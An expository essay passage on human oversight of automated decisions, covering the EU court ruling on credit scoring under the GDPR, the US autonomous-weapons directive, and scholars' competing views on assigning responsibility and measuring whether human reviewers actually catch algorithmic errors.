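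A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score may be deferring to the score, or its loan officers may be checking carefully and finding the scores accurate. Telling these apart would require cases in which the bank had good evidence that a low score was wrong, and a count of how often it lent anyway. The court did not need to make this distinction, because it was concerned with the score's effect on the applicant. It also set no percentage above which a score plays a determining role, so a bank that weighs several other factors may fall outside the ruling.

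The judgment did not ban credit scores. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court still had to decide whether national law contained a valid exception. The GDPR allows automated decisions when a contract requires them, when a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards include the right to have a person intervene, to state one's view and to contest the decision.

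An applicant's right to state their view may contribute more to the independence of the check than the human reviewer does. An applicant can show that a recorded debt belongs to somebody else, which gives the reviewer evidence that the machine never had. But the reviewer still starts from a refusal, and only people who complain get a review.

The rule behind the judgment may change. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions and make such decisions easier. This proposal is part of the GDPR reform and separate from the AI Act amendment. In mid-2026 the law firm Noerr reported that the Commission and the member states disagreed substantially over the reform and that the talks had made no decisive progress.

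### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not cover military systems. In the United States, the main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the directive, these weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

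The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgement by choosing the weapon, the area and the kind of target before launch. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exemptions include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against very fast or massed attacks. Patriot's automatic mode provides this kind of defence.

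In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) defended this approach and described it as still US policy in November 2025. She argues that a person in the loop can create a false sense of security and sometimes makes an accident more likely. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot's hands must stay off the control stick, because the computer sets the right angle more reliably. The pilot watches the launch and remains responsible for the aircraft.

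The flexible wording suits both a catapult launch and a missile battery, but violations are hard to identify because "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. Hawley found that developers had satisfied an earlier demand for human control with little more than a person's presence at the controls. The directive is also an internal rule, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

In April 2026, ARI, an American advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it would not apply to time-critical defensive systems. ARI argues that without a few seconds to think, an operator can end up approving the weapon's decisions automatically.

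An operator can press a button in five seconds but can seldom find new evidence in that time. Even a minute was not enough for the crew that shot down the Tornado. The exclusion for defensive systems would probably also have applied to the Patriots used in 2003. The rule could still prevent some mistakes if the weapon did not fire when nobody answered. If it fired after five seconds without an answer, hesitating would again count as agreeing to the launch.

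### Who answers for a failed check

Any rule that puts a person in charge can also make that person the one to blame. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". The reprimand that an Army board recommended after the F/A-18 shootdown may be an example. Three positions on human oversight address this objection differently.

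**A person must control each grave decision.** Many supporters of a ban on offensive autonomous weapons want every use of force to remain under "meaningful human control". They can cite Scharre's argument that people can limit repeated errors. They can also make a moral argument that does not depend on error rates, which is that whoever decides to kill should be able to understand what that means and answer for it.

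The objection about blame is most serious for this position, which gives the operator the most responsibility. Its supporters can reply that an operator without enough time or information has no meaningful control, so the rule would forbid the attack. That protects the operator only if somebody checks before the attack that the operator has enough of both. Kahn answers that armed forces already assign responsibility when a ship runs aground, and will do the same for autonomous weapons. But assigning responsibility for an accident does not show that the person held responsible could have prevented it.

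The position also has a military drawback. An enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator, and a weapon that needs approval would then have to break off its attack. ARI regards this as the strongest argument for autonomy, but points out that without communications, nobody can recall a weapon that has made a mistake.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that the machine should be certified and the person's role limited. She describes two mistakes made under human control. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. A controller on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but a colleague on the same plane who was talking to the fighters did not know. In 1999, an American aircraft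 bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had supplied the wrong coordinates and the review missed the error.

Cummings concludes that the moment of attack is a bad time to rely on human judgement. She would have people decide in advance which targets are legitimate and under what conditions. Rigorous tests would then have to show that an autonomous weapon identifies targets and follows the rules of engagement better than people do in similar circumstances. In 2019 she thought only weapons aimed at fixed, well-mapped targets met this standard. If others ever met it, she thinks armed forces would have a duty to use them.

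This moves the blame to people who had more time. Cummings would place the burden of proof on manufacturers and the military, and end American arms makers' legal protection from claims over battlefield accidents. Officials who approve a target days in advance at least have time to ask for another map. But the embassy bombing resulted from this kind of advance planning, so certifying the weapon would not have prevented it.

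Certification also requires tests that can reveal rare failures. Cummings concedes that engineers did not know how to predict when a vision system would misidentify an object. The 737 MAX passed certification on the basis of a wrong assumption about its pilots, so a certificate is reliable only if the tests behind it are sound. ARI proposes that manufacturers disclose known failure modes and representative training data before the military awards a contract. Buyers could then at least see where the evidence is weak.

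**Agencies must show that human oversight works before they rely on it.** Ben Green of the University of Michigan took this position in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after surveying 41 such policies. He argued that people often cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight then makes faulty systems look acceptable. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to support its plan for human oversight with evidence. He would also have the public be able to review that justification before the agency uses the system.

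Gaube and colleagues suggest that such evidence should measure how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, including harm that the overseers cause. Suppose a system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers correct 20 of these errors but also reverse 15 correct decisions. An agency that counted only the corrections would report that its reviewers caught 20% of the errors, but the number of wrong decisions has fallen only from 100 to 95. If the reversals deny benefits to people who need them, the review may have caused more harm than it prevented.

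Green's requirement could keep agencies from adopting useful systems, because good trials cost money and rare errors take a long time to appear. People may also be more careful in a trial than after months of routine work. An agency could reduce both problems by starting with a limited number of cases and continuing to measure its reviewers' performance once the system is in use.

This position best answers the objection about blame, because it starts from the possibility that nobody could have intervened. If the trial shows that reviewers cannot catch the errors, the agency is not allowed to present the reviewers as a safeguard. An agency that passes might still accuse a reviewer of negligence after a mistake, arguing that the trial proved its oversight works. But the trial also measures how often reviewers miss errors. If competent reviewers missed 20% of errors in the trial, a single miss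 in service does not prove carelessness, and the officials who accepted that rate share responsibility for the result.
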